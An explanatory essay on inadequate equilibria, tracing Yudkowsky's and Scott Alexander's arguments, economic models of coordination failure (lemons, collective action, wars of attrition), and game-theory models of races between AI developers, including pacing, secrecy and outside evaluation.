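# Inadequate Equilibria: Why Societies Fail to Act on Problems They Know About

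## What the argument claims and where it comes from

An inadequate equilibrium is a situation in which a known, fixable problem persists because nobody involved gains by changing course first, even though most would prefer another arrangement. The AI researcher and decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. It has since become one of the main reasons for pessimism about whether societies will deal with the risks of AI in time. Most of the idea comes from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

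Scientific publishing is an example. Many researchers would like journals to print more negative results and to have authors register their plans before collecting data, because a literature that consists mostly of striking findings misleads readers. But a journal that changed its policy alone would publish duller papers than its rivals, and a scientist who alone adopted stricter statistical methods would have fewer striking results to show. Each would change if everyone else did, so the current practices continue even though the people who follow them complain about them.

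The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used this case in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the forerunner of Yudkowsky's book. The name comes from an Allen Ginsberg poem, in which Moloch stands for whatever makes a civilisation miserable against its members' wishes. Alexander collected fourteen examples, including arms races and corporate subsidies, and found the same pattern in all of them. Rivals compete for something, one of them discovers that sacrificing some other value brings an advantage, and the rest must make the same sacrifice or lose. They end up in about the same positions relative to one another, but all worse off. In his most extreme example, the citizens of an imaginary country give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. They all hate the rule, but none can safely drop it because custom obliges everyone to kill anyone who stops or who fails to enforce the custom.

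Yudkowsky borrowed the image for a chapter called "Moloch's Toolbox", but he started from a more personal question, which he asks in the book's opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*: "When should I think that I may be able to do something unusually well?" He answers that it depends on the incentives in the field. An outsider who believes everyone has missed a mistake is probably wrong if thousands of able people are rewarded for spotting it, but an obvious mistake can last for decades if nobody gains by correcting it. Alexander, reviewing the book in *Book Review* (2017), treated it as an economist's version of the problem of evil, in which the puzzle is why so much stays bad if competition is so good at seizing opportunities.

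### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

An equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can gain by changing strategy unless others change theirs too. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. The outcome need not be good for anybody. To explain how an equilibrium can be bad, Yudkowsky distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse.

A price is *efficient* relative to an observer who cannot predict its average movement. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not changing. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, which is zero. The price may still jump tomorrow, but nobody with only this information can expect to profit from it. Prices in large stock markets are close to efficient because anyone who finds a predictable error can trade on it, and the trade moves the price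 towards the right level.

A market is *inexploitable* if an individual cannot profit from spotting its errors, whether or not it has any. Yudkowsky gives the example of a town where 10,000 houses are for sale. Some 20,000 buyers believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 professional investors expect a fall. Investors who expect a share to fall can borrow it, sell it and buy it back later for less, but they cannot do this with a house, so they can only stay away. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up, and the price ends too high. Everyone who follows the local economy may know this, but only those who already own a house to sell can make money from it.

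*Adequate* describes a system that has already taken the cheap, available improvements towards a stated goal. The word only has meaning relative to a goal and a price, so the same institution can be adequate at one thing and very bad at another. Yudkowsky's example is a part of society that is "adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000", meaning that there are no obvious unused opportunities to save that many lives for that little money.

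Yudkowsky uses a simple model of academic research to show how a system can be inexploitable and still inadequate. Researchers want citations, and somebody will take up any visible project that promises two citations per day of work. Projects also need a funder. Suppose first that funders care only about health, measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by how healthy they are). A neglected project that yields 1,000 such years per dollar will then not stay neglected for long, because a single altruistic researcher willing to forgo citations can take it up and get it funded. A second altruist takes the next best project, at 500 years per dollar, and the field improves one person at a time.

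Now suppose that funders want prestige instead, and will pay $50,000 to have their names appear next to Stephen Hawking's. A project that would yield 100 healthy years per dollar, but few citations and no glamour, goes undone. An altruistic researcher who wants to do it finds no funder, and an altruistic funder finds no qualified researcher. Everyone in the field still competes hard for citations and prestige, so no easy gains in either are left for a newcomer. Yudkowsky admits that the model omits some things, including how clumsily researchers and funders find each other. The rest of the argument depends on the model's main point, that one well-placed altruist has room to act when one part of the system is broken but usually not when two are.

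Someone who sees that a system is fiercely competitive may wrongly conclude that it must be doing its job, since otherwise somebody would have stepped in. Someone who sees that it does its job badly may make the opposite mistake and conclude that a newcomer could easily take over by doing the job better. Yudkowsky calls this second mistake the Free Energy Fallacy, "free energy" being his term for reward that nobody has yet claimed. The newcomer still has to win money and attention from people who hand them out for other reasons. Yudkowsky argues that systems get stuck this way because decision-makers do not benefit from the right decision, because knowledge cannot reach them, and because some equilibria are ones that no one can leave by acting alone.

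### Modest epistemology

Yudkowsky argues against a habit of mind he calls modest epistemology, the view that one should defer to experts or to the crowd and distrust one's own judgement that they are wrong. There are respectable arguments for this view. The software developer Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky quotes as an extreme case, proposed to follow majority opinion on most questions, because the average person who did so would be right more often. Others appeal to research on self-assessment. In the original study of the Dunning–Kruger effect, people who scored in the bottom half tended to think they had beaten about 60% of test-takers, and people in the top half about 70%, so feeling competent is weak evidence of being competent. There is also an argument from symmetry, that if you conclude from a disagreement that the other side reasons badly, the other side can conclude the same about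 you.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that this reasoning leads to the same conclusion whatever the institution is like. Deferring to the stock market and deferring to a central bank committee count as equally modest, even though traders lose money when they are wrong and the committee's members do not. He thinks one should look at such differences before deciding whom to trust. He also points out that disagreeing with an institution is often easier than it sounds. When he disagreed with the Bank of Japan about monetary policy, he was picking a side in a dispute between economists, which takes far less skill than working out a better policy himself.

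Reviewers found this half of the book weaker. Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people outperforming others. Alexander replied that this is the wrong test, because modesty is meant to prevent serious mistakes, and avoiding a mistake leaves no visible achievement to count. Alexander's father used to come out of sales presentations for time-share holiday flats convinced that he should buy one, and each time he was saved by being reminded that other buyers had regretted it. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), reached a similar conclusion. The reviewer doubted that modesty does harm in general, but credited Yudkowsky with clues to the areas where it does.

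Yudkowsky also warned of the opposite danger, that anyone who relaxes their self-doubt a little can argue that almost any institution is inadequate. He thought a person who finds inadequacy everywhere has stopped observing, and he wanted people to test each diagnosis. For example, some parents drove for hours every month to get their babies a safer alternative to a harmful intravenous formula from the one hospital that supplied it. This rules out the cynical explanation that the harmful formula stayed in use for so long because parents do not much care about their babies.

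### The argument applied to AI

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* says the book is not about AI, but ranks it among the institute's most important nontechnical publications because it explains the background models behind MIRI's judgements of projects and strategies. The opening chapter does take one of its examples from AI research. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015, plenty of people worked on making AI more capable and almost nobody worked on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that remain safe as their abilities grow. He argues that, given how academics earn their rewards, their silence on alignment was weak evidence that there was no useful work to do.

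Pessimists about AI extend this from one neglected research topic to a whole industry and the governments around it. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Insiders, meaning the people who build the most capable AI systems and know them at first hand, recognise that these systems could do catastrophic harm.
2. Each developer, and each country, loses by slowing down or taking costly precautions alone, because its rivals carry on.
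3. No existing body can bind all of them at once.
4. Societies have performed poorly on easier problems, including some with cheap and well-known solutions.
5. Adequate action on AI is therefore unlikely.

The claims about insiders, incentives and missing authority together describe a trap, and the claim about past performance suggests that people seldom get out of such traps. Adequacy is always relative to a goal and to what people must give up to reach it, so the conclusion also depends on how much reduction in risk its supporters would count as enough, and how much money or delay they would accept to get it. Supporters may leave these amounts unstated.

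A critic can deny that insiders recognise any such danger, or doubt that those who speak of it mean what they say. A defender of modest epistemology could add that if companies full of specialists press on, they may have good reason to think the risk manageable. Surveys of researchers and statements that people make against their own commercial interest are relevant evidence here. If insiders sincerely disagree about the danger, the obstacle is a lack of agreed evidence, which better coordination would not remove.

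Two replies dispute the claim that each party loses by acting alone. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a response to the 2014 essay, objects that Alexander appears to assume completely selfish people, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated from his own fights with bureaucracies that about two-thirds of the time, the trouble came down to one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. In those cases there is no trap, and the remedy is to persuade or replace that person. But Aaronson's figure is based on his memory of dealing with officials, who don't have competitors waiting to overtake them as AI companies do. Formal models can show how much goodwill it takes to stop a race, and laboratory experiments can show how much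 goodwill people display when their own money is at stake.

The claim that no body can bind all developers is only about the present, and critics answer that governments can create such a body or that developers can bind themselves. One way to do this is an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign. Alexander mentions such contracts as a possible way for people to leave Facebook together, but adds that they are hard to organise. The relevant evidence is the history of treaties, regulation and voluntary agreements among rivals.

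The argument can be criticised for generalising too far from the chosen failures in its track record. Yudkowsky introduced his Bank of Japan story as cherry-picked. Such a story can illustrate a mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism operates. Estimating that requires evidence that wasn't selected for bad outcomes, such as statistical studies, histories that include the problems people solved, and comparisons of how different countries responded to the same threat, like COVID-19.

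Someone could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because AI may not resemble the easier problems. Far more people have a stake in avoiding a catastrophe than in the fat content of an infant formula, and they may work hard to prevent one once they see it coming. The researcher Stefan Schubert named the tendency to underestimate such efforts "sleepwalk bias". Pessimists can answer that societies usually learn from repeated failures, and that a severe enough accident with AI might allow no second attempt. The closest available evidence on which expectation is sounder is how voters, companies and governments have behaved after smaller disasters.

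## Theory: how everyone can see a problem and nobody act

Economists had worked out most of the parts of Yudkowsky's argument decades before he put them together. Each of his three causes (misplaced incentives, knowledge that does not reach decision-makers, and equilibria that no one can escape by acting alone) has its own models in economics, and these models imply different fixes.

### Decision-makers who do not bear the cost

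A principal–agent problem arises when one person (the agent) makes decisions on behalf of another (the principal), who cannot fully observe or reward the agent's work. Suppose an official must decide whether to approve a treatment that has a 90% chance of working. Success is worth 100 to the public and failure is worth −200, so approval is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 to the public on average. The official gets credit worth 1 if the treatment works and blame worth −20 if it fails, so approval is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 to the official on average. A self-interested official therefore refuses, despite having the same information as everyone else.

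Yudkowsky gives the example of job interviews. Companies seldom judge interviewers by how well their recruits turn out, and almost never by the later careers of the people they rejected, so an interviewer may as well pick whoever would be pleasant to have around. An owner who notices this can change how interviewers earn their bonuses. The public has a harder time disciplining an official, because each of its millions of members would have to do the work of campaigning but get only a tiny share of the benefit.

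### Knowledge that nobody can credibly pass on

A decision-maker with the right incentives still needs to know what to do, and the people who know may be unable to prove it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how damaging this can be. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

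His example is the used-car market, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad one) and the buyer does not. In the model, the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so all of them should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car for sale then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price p, the average quality is p/2 and buyers value it at 3p/4, which is always less than the price. No car sells, and the traders lose a potential gain averaging 0.5 per car. The cars would sell if sellers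 knew as little about their quality as buyers do.

Akerlof thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As premiums rise, the healthiest customers drop out first, and the insurer has to charge the rest even more. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65.

Yudkowsky applies the model to warnings. Someone who knows of a serious, fixable problem competes for attention with many people who sound just as urgent about lesser ones, and an audience that cannot check their claims discounts them all. Insisting that this problem really matters does not help, because anyone can say that. The comparison with used cars is loose, because Akerlof's result depends on the owners of good cars withdrawing when the price falls, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence that honest people give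 up warning sooner than dishonest ones. Akerlof also described merchants who make their living by identifying and guaranteeing good quality. Independent testing can do something similar for a warning, and so can a statement that costs the speaker money.

### Arrangements that no one can leave alone

A problem can last even when everyone knows the same things and bears the consequences. Suppose ten researchers publish in an old journal that is worth 6 to each of them. A new journal with better standards would be worth 10 to each, but only if at least six of them move. If fewer move, nobody reads the new journal and those who moved get 0. A researcher who stays gets 6 whatever the others do.

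If all ten stay, a researcher who moves alone drops from 6 to 0. If all ten have moved, one who goes back drops from 10 to 6. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although everyone prefers the new journal. No split between the journals is stable. With fewer than six people at the new journal, those who moved do better by returning, and with six or more, those who stayed do better by following.

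A researcher considering a move needs at least five of the other nine to move too. If she gives this a probability of p, moving is worth 10p to her on average and staying is worth 6, so she moves only if p is above 60%. If she expects the others to decide independently, she must think each of them is at least about 54% likely to move. She may know that all nine would prefer the new journal and still stay where she is, because her decision depends on what she expects them to do, and they are equally unsure about her. A plan to move on a certain date would help if it became common knowledge, so that everyone knew of it, knew that the others knew, and so on.

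How confident she needs to be depends on the payoffs. If the new journal were worth only 7, she would have to be about 86% sure that the others would move. If it kept its original value but a failed move left her with 3 instead of 0, because she could still send her paper to the old journal, 43% would be enough. So people may never make a modest improvement that all of them want if a failed attempt would leave them much worse off, and making it easier to go back can matter as much as making the new option better.

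Yudkowsky is most troubled by cases in which several such systems hold each other in place. Universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so the best papers go to those journals, which keeps them prestigious. Suppose the new journal is worth 10 only if enough colleagues move to it and hiring committees also count its papers. If the two are independent, a researcher who is 80% sure of her colleagues and 70% sure of the committees is only 56% sure of both, so she stays with the old journal. The committees then see no reason to count a new journal that has no good papers.

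Venture capital can get stuck in a similar way. A new company usually needs several rounds of funding, and it fails if it can't raise one of them. Early investors may turn down a founder they think highly of because they expect later investors to be prejudiced against her. Those later investors may not be prejudiced either, and may only expect prejudice from the investors after them.

People do sometimes escape a bad equilibrium. Yudkowsky mentions a few cases in which a journal's whole editorial board resigned and started a new journal, and the field switched to it.

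### When agreement is not enough

The ten researchers are in what game theorists call a coordination game. An agreement they all trust would solve their problem, because nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do.

Suppose the same ten researchers can rerun one another's experiments. Each researcher who does this uses time worth 6 to her and makes the literature more reliable, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. If all of them do it, each ends up with 10 − 6 = 4, and if nobody does, each gets 0. But a researcher gains only 1 from her own reruns, so she is always 5 better off not doing them. The table shows one researcher's payoff in the two games.

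| Her choice | All nine others act | None of the others acts |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the new journal | 10 | 0 |
| Stay with the old journal | 6 | 6 |
| Rerun an experiment | 4 | −5 |
| Leave it to others | 9 | 0 |

Even if all ten researchers signed a pledge to rerun experiments and sincerely thought it a good one, each would still gain by breaking it. They need either enforcement or a reason to care about future years. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and all of them stop rerunning experiments for good after the first breach. A cheat then gets 9 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest researcher gets 4 every year. Honesty is then worthwhile for anyone who values next year's payoff at least five-ninths as much as this year's. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) treats both long working hours and AI development as dilemmas of this kind, and points out that such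 cooperation is possible only if the players are patient, the game has no end, and everyone can see what the others do.

Goodwill can also help, depending on how many people benefit. If people are only 95% selfish, as *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* proposed, each researcher might value a colleague's gain at 5% of her own. Rerunning an experiment leaves her 5 worse off and gives nine colleagues 1 each. She values their gains at 0.45 in total, so she still wouldn't rerun it. She would if more than a hundred colleagues each gained 1. Her goodwill makes little difference in the journal example, because a researcher who moves alone helps nobody.

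Yudkowsky is unsurprised when people fail in prisoner's dilemmas where nothing enforces cooperation, but he is frustrated when they fail to reach a better arrangement that would be stable once they got there. It therefore matters a great deal which of these two situations rival AI developers are in, and models of AI races disagree about this.

### Why groups and governments delay

The economist Mancur Olson applied this reasoning to politics in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and the method, unless somebody forces them to or rewards those who take part. The political economist Elinor Ostrom records that this claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Free Rider Problem* describes the situation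 as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and wins an industry $3 million. If the industry has two equal firms, each gains $1.5 million, so either would pay for the whole campaign alone. If it has a thousand equal firms, each gains $3,000, so none would. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, collective action is possible if the group is small enough or if "selective incentives" reach members individually. This helps explain how a handful of companies can out-lobby millions of consumers. According to Olson, even small groups usually do less than would be best for them, and their largest members tend to pay more than their share.

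The claim about size has not held up well. In *The Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out that it conflicts with empirical findings. They explained those findings by noting that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. If a campaign costs the same however many people benefit, a large group needs only a few members who are rich or keen enough to pay for it.

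In Olson's groups, members know what the others want, but people often conceal what they want. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) starts from the observation that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide this while the opposition looks weak. Suppose ten citizens all privately want change. Two of them will protest once one other person does, a third once two people do, a fourth once three do, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. Nobody protests until one of the first two loses her fear and goes out alone. The other joins her, the third citizen follows, and soon all ten are in the street. If the fourth citizen had waited for four people instead of three, the protest would have stopped at three.

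Someone who counted protesters the day before would have found none in either case. The economist Timur Kuran's later article *Now out of Never* uses this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part in them. Yudkowsky explains the sudden acceptance of gay marriage in American politics in much the same way. He also wrote in 2017 that he often heard from AI researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI but did not dare to say so publicly. Kuran's model offers a reason why a bad arrangement can last when most people privately reject it, but it also implies that such an arrangement may be much closer to collapse than it looks.

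In other cases everyone openly agrees that a policy must change but disagrees about who should pay. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why governments put off ending large deficits and high inflation even though waiting makes it more expensive. They modelled the delay as a war of attrition between two groups. The group that gives in first pays most of the new taxes, and neither group knows how much the delay is hurting the other.

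Suppose the taxes come to 100 and the group that gives in must pay 70 of them, so outlasting the other side saves 40. If another month of inflation costs a group 4, it will hold out as long as it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival will give in that month. If the loser has to pay 90, outlasting the rival saves 80, and a 5% chance is enough. The more unequal the burden, the longer the expected delay. As months pass without a surrender, each side also comes to think its rival is tougher than it had thought, until one decides that waiting is no longer worthwhile and accepts terms it turned down earlier. The plan with which Raymond Poincaré stabilised French finances in 1926 was quite similar to one he had proposed in 1924. Alesina and Drazen did not claim that their model fits every case.

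A reform can also fail because people who would gain from it do not know that they would. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) gives an example, adapted here to 100 voters. Forty work in an industry that will benefit from freer trade, and each will gain $200. The other sixty work in a protected industry. Twenty of them will switch successfully and also gain $200, while the remaining forty will each lose $200. Sixty people therefore gain, and the country as a whole is $4,000 better off. But nobody in the protected industry knows whether she will be among the twenty who gain. With a one-in-three chance of gaining, she expects to lose about $67 on average. All sixty vote against the reform, even though everyone knows that a majority would end up better off.

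Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that most of them come to regret, but they can then repeal it. If they reject a good reform, they learn nothing and will reject it again. The winners could promise to compensate the losers, but once the reform is in place the winners are a majority and can vote to break the promise. In a comment with the same title, Ciccone (2004) used the same trade model to show that uncertainty can also help a reform survive. Once it is in force, people have a reason to move into the industries that benefit, and those who have moved will vote to keep it.

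### What the models can establish

These models prove that a bad arrangement can last among rational, well-informed people. The survival of a problem therefore does not show that it is harmless, or that the people involved are stupid or wicked. But the models do not show how often people get stuck. The journal example has both a good and a bad equilibrium, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the ten researchers will reach. The payoffs are also invented, and a real researcher who stays with the old journal may doubt that the new one is worth 10.

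Some readers will also suspect that a theory with this many causes can explain anything. A theorist can blame a reform's failure on poor incentives, distrusted experts, a coordination trap or a war of attrition, and attribute its sudden success to hidden preferences. Yudkowsky comes close to conceding this when he calls his three categories somewhat arbitrary and admits that he fit cognitive biases under asymmetric information by sleight of hand.

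The best reply is that each mechanism predicts something different. If the obstacle is a coordination game, a credible shared date for switching should be enough, and the new arrangement should then last without enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement should fail unless somebody punishes defectors. If people distrust a warning because they cannot check it, a tester they trust should help. Voters like those in Fernandez and Rodrik's model should come to support a reform after living under it. The two economists cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. These cases are only a weak test, because the model was built to explain this pattern.

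In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) used the war-of-attrition model to guide their study of a large sample of countries. They found that stabilisations were more likely during crises, at the start of a new government's term and under governments with large majorities. This fits the idea that delay ends when waiting becomes too painful or one side becomes dominant, although other theories also predict reform in a crisis.

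Such tests count as evidence only if the theorist names the mechanism before looking at the outcome. They also give little support to the broader claim that societies are generally inadequate, because that claim does not depend on any one mechanism.

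## Theory: models of rival AI developers

An AI developer that skimps on safety may finish ahead of its rivals, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone, itself included. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of this choice. They assumed that the first team to succeed would have a very powerful AI, and worked out how careful each team would be.

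Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

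Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Capabilities range evenly from 0 to µ, so a high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, in which case its AI is now more dangerous. Teams therefore choose s = µ/(en), where the gain and loss balance, or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own AI more dangerous.

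Knowing more can also make teams less careful. The table shows the probability of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability cut corners on safety if they are weak. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader's caution depends on how close the runner-up is. A leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability sets its safety at only 0.3, because if it were more cautious, the runner-up would be tempted to take risks and overtake it.

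Both findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, µ is 6 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. With two teams, a µ of 1 and the same enmity, revealing every team's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

The finding about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption in a model of two rival states. A lead of 0.5 might give a state a 62% or a 99% chance of winning, depending on how "decisive" the race is. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less.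 One of the paper's historical examples is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Theorists also disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But in an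 earlier model of a dangerous race, Polborn (2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness. Whether more developers mean less safety therefore depends on details of the race that can't be determined from theory alone.

### When firms can respond to each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* decide only once how careful to be, whereas real developers can watch each other and change their plans. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. In September 2026 they followed it with a model where firms can also slow down and speed up again. The later model allows for pacing, in which developers limit how fast the most capable systems advance so that safety work can keep up.

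In the pacing model, two firms each choose how fast to advance their capability, at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, less than 1, and determines how much capability is safe at any time. Once the leading firm passes that threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. The hazard is the rate at which such a disaster occurs, so a constant hazard of 0.1 per year means a chance of about 9.5% in the first year. Each firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's does.

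Suppose both firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If they race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. If they pace, they advance at speed g and stay at the threshold, so their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate, and joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

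With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the firms discount future profits at 0.6 per year, a steep rate chosen to keep the numbers simple, pacing is worth 2.0 times a firm's current annual profits. Racing is worth 2.22 times current annual profits if the hazard is 0.05, but 1.82 times if it is 0.15.

Firms may race even when both would be better off pacing. A firm that slows down alone gives up some of its own growth while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. The loss from slowing down is (1 − g)α, or 0.25 in the example, so a leader whose rival never slows down will do so only if the hazard is higher than that. Joint pacing benefits both firms at a lower hazard cutoff, and passing that cutoff makes pacing possible but does not rule out a race.

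| Hazard | In the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

These cutoffs apply to firms that react only to the current state of the race. If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, the relevant figure is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

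Between the cutoffs, the firms face a coordination problem like that of the researchers who would all prefer a new journal. Each will slow down if it expects the other to do so, and race if it expects the other to race. Even a small loss can keep a firm from slowing down alone. In one of the economists' examples, a firm with a slight lead races because slowing down against a rival that always races would leave it about 1.5% worse off.

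Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.04 and 0.1, because firms give up less speed to stay safe. But firms far beyond the threshold may keep racing, since waiting for safety to catch up would slow their growth while leaving them exposed to disaster.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

So far, each firm can see immediately what the other is doing. In practice, a developer may run a new model internally long before releasing it. Suppose each firm learns of the other's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm can then promise to pace, race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The rival will start racing when it finds out, but the cheating firm keeps its lead and the extra profits from it until a disaster occurs.

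With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 2.0. If the delay is half a year, cheating is worth 1.94, so neither firm cheats. If the delay is a year, cheating is worth 2.04 and pacing collapses. The longest delay at which the firms can sustain pacing is about nine months at this hazard and about two years at a hazard of 0.2. Above 0.25, they can sustain it whatever the delay. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so openness can make restraint possible but cannot guarantee it.

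Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In the pacing model, this information helps because it exposes any breach of the agreement. Information usually adds to the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams have no agreement to keep and learn how close their rivals are before deciding how careful to be.

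*Racing to Ruin* also finds that long delays can make an endless race self-enforcing and that fast enough detection ensures both firms eventually stop, but this assumes that each firm is sure its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that fear their rival might never stop. In one of their examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together is possible if firms take more than about 2.3 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither does. Below about 0.56 periods, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival would follow almost immediately. So little trust can be enough for firms to stop because the example has an extreme hazard of 1 per period. Still, it suggests that a modest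 improvement in monitoring could backfire when rivals deeply distrust each other.

### What the pacing model leaves out

The pacing model covers only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh point out that one result from *Racing to Ruin*, a limit on how far firms will advance before stopping, extends to any number of firms. But the argument requires each firm to see immediately when another stops. The disagreement between the static models is another reason not to assume that what works for two developers would work for six.

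Unlike real developers, both firms in the model also agree on the size of the hazard. In the example, if one firm puts it at 0.05 and the other at 0.2, the more optimistic firm expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does, and its racing exposes both to the risk. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. A shared and credible estimate of the danger might therefore encourage restraint more than another promise to be careful would.

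These models also leave out governments, which may care about things other than profit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, drawing on surveys of AI researchers, and allows a state to regard losing control of AI as worse than losing the race. If the states think losing control is much worse, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it is not so bad and they are almost level, both race. In between, they may both be willing to pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

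Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see the danger. Their evidence includes open letters and a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But their model depends on how the rival governments see the risk, and public worry is only indirect evidence of that.

The pacing model's most important omission is harm to outsiders. In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, but the public could lose far more. In the example, at a hazard of 0.08, the firms race and do not want to slow down, so neither an agreement between them nor better monitoring would change their behavior. Somebody would have to make them bear more of the potential damage or limit their speed by law.

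### Is a race inevitable?

Dasdan treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma and calculates that advanced AI is far harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But building more drones did not expose the builder to a disaster shared with the enemy. In the pacing model, rivals have a selfish reason to hold back because they do share such a danger.

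Dasdan assumes that developers always gain by pressing on. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, whether they gain depends on the hazard, the rewards of growth and the speed of safety research. A race is unavoidable only if the hazard is low compared with the profits firms would give up by slowing down. Nobody has measured this hazard for real AI systems, so we cannot tell from the model which of its three regions developers are in.

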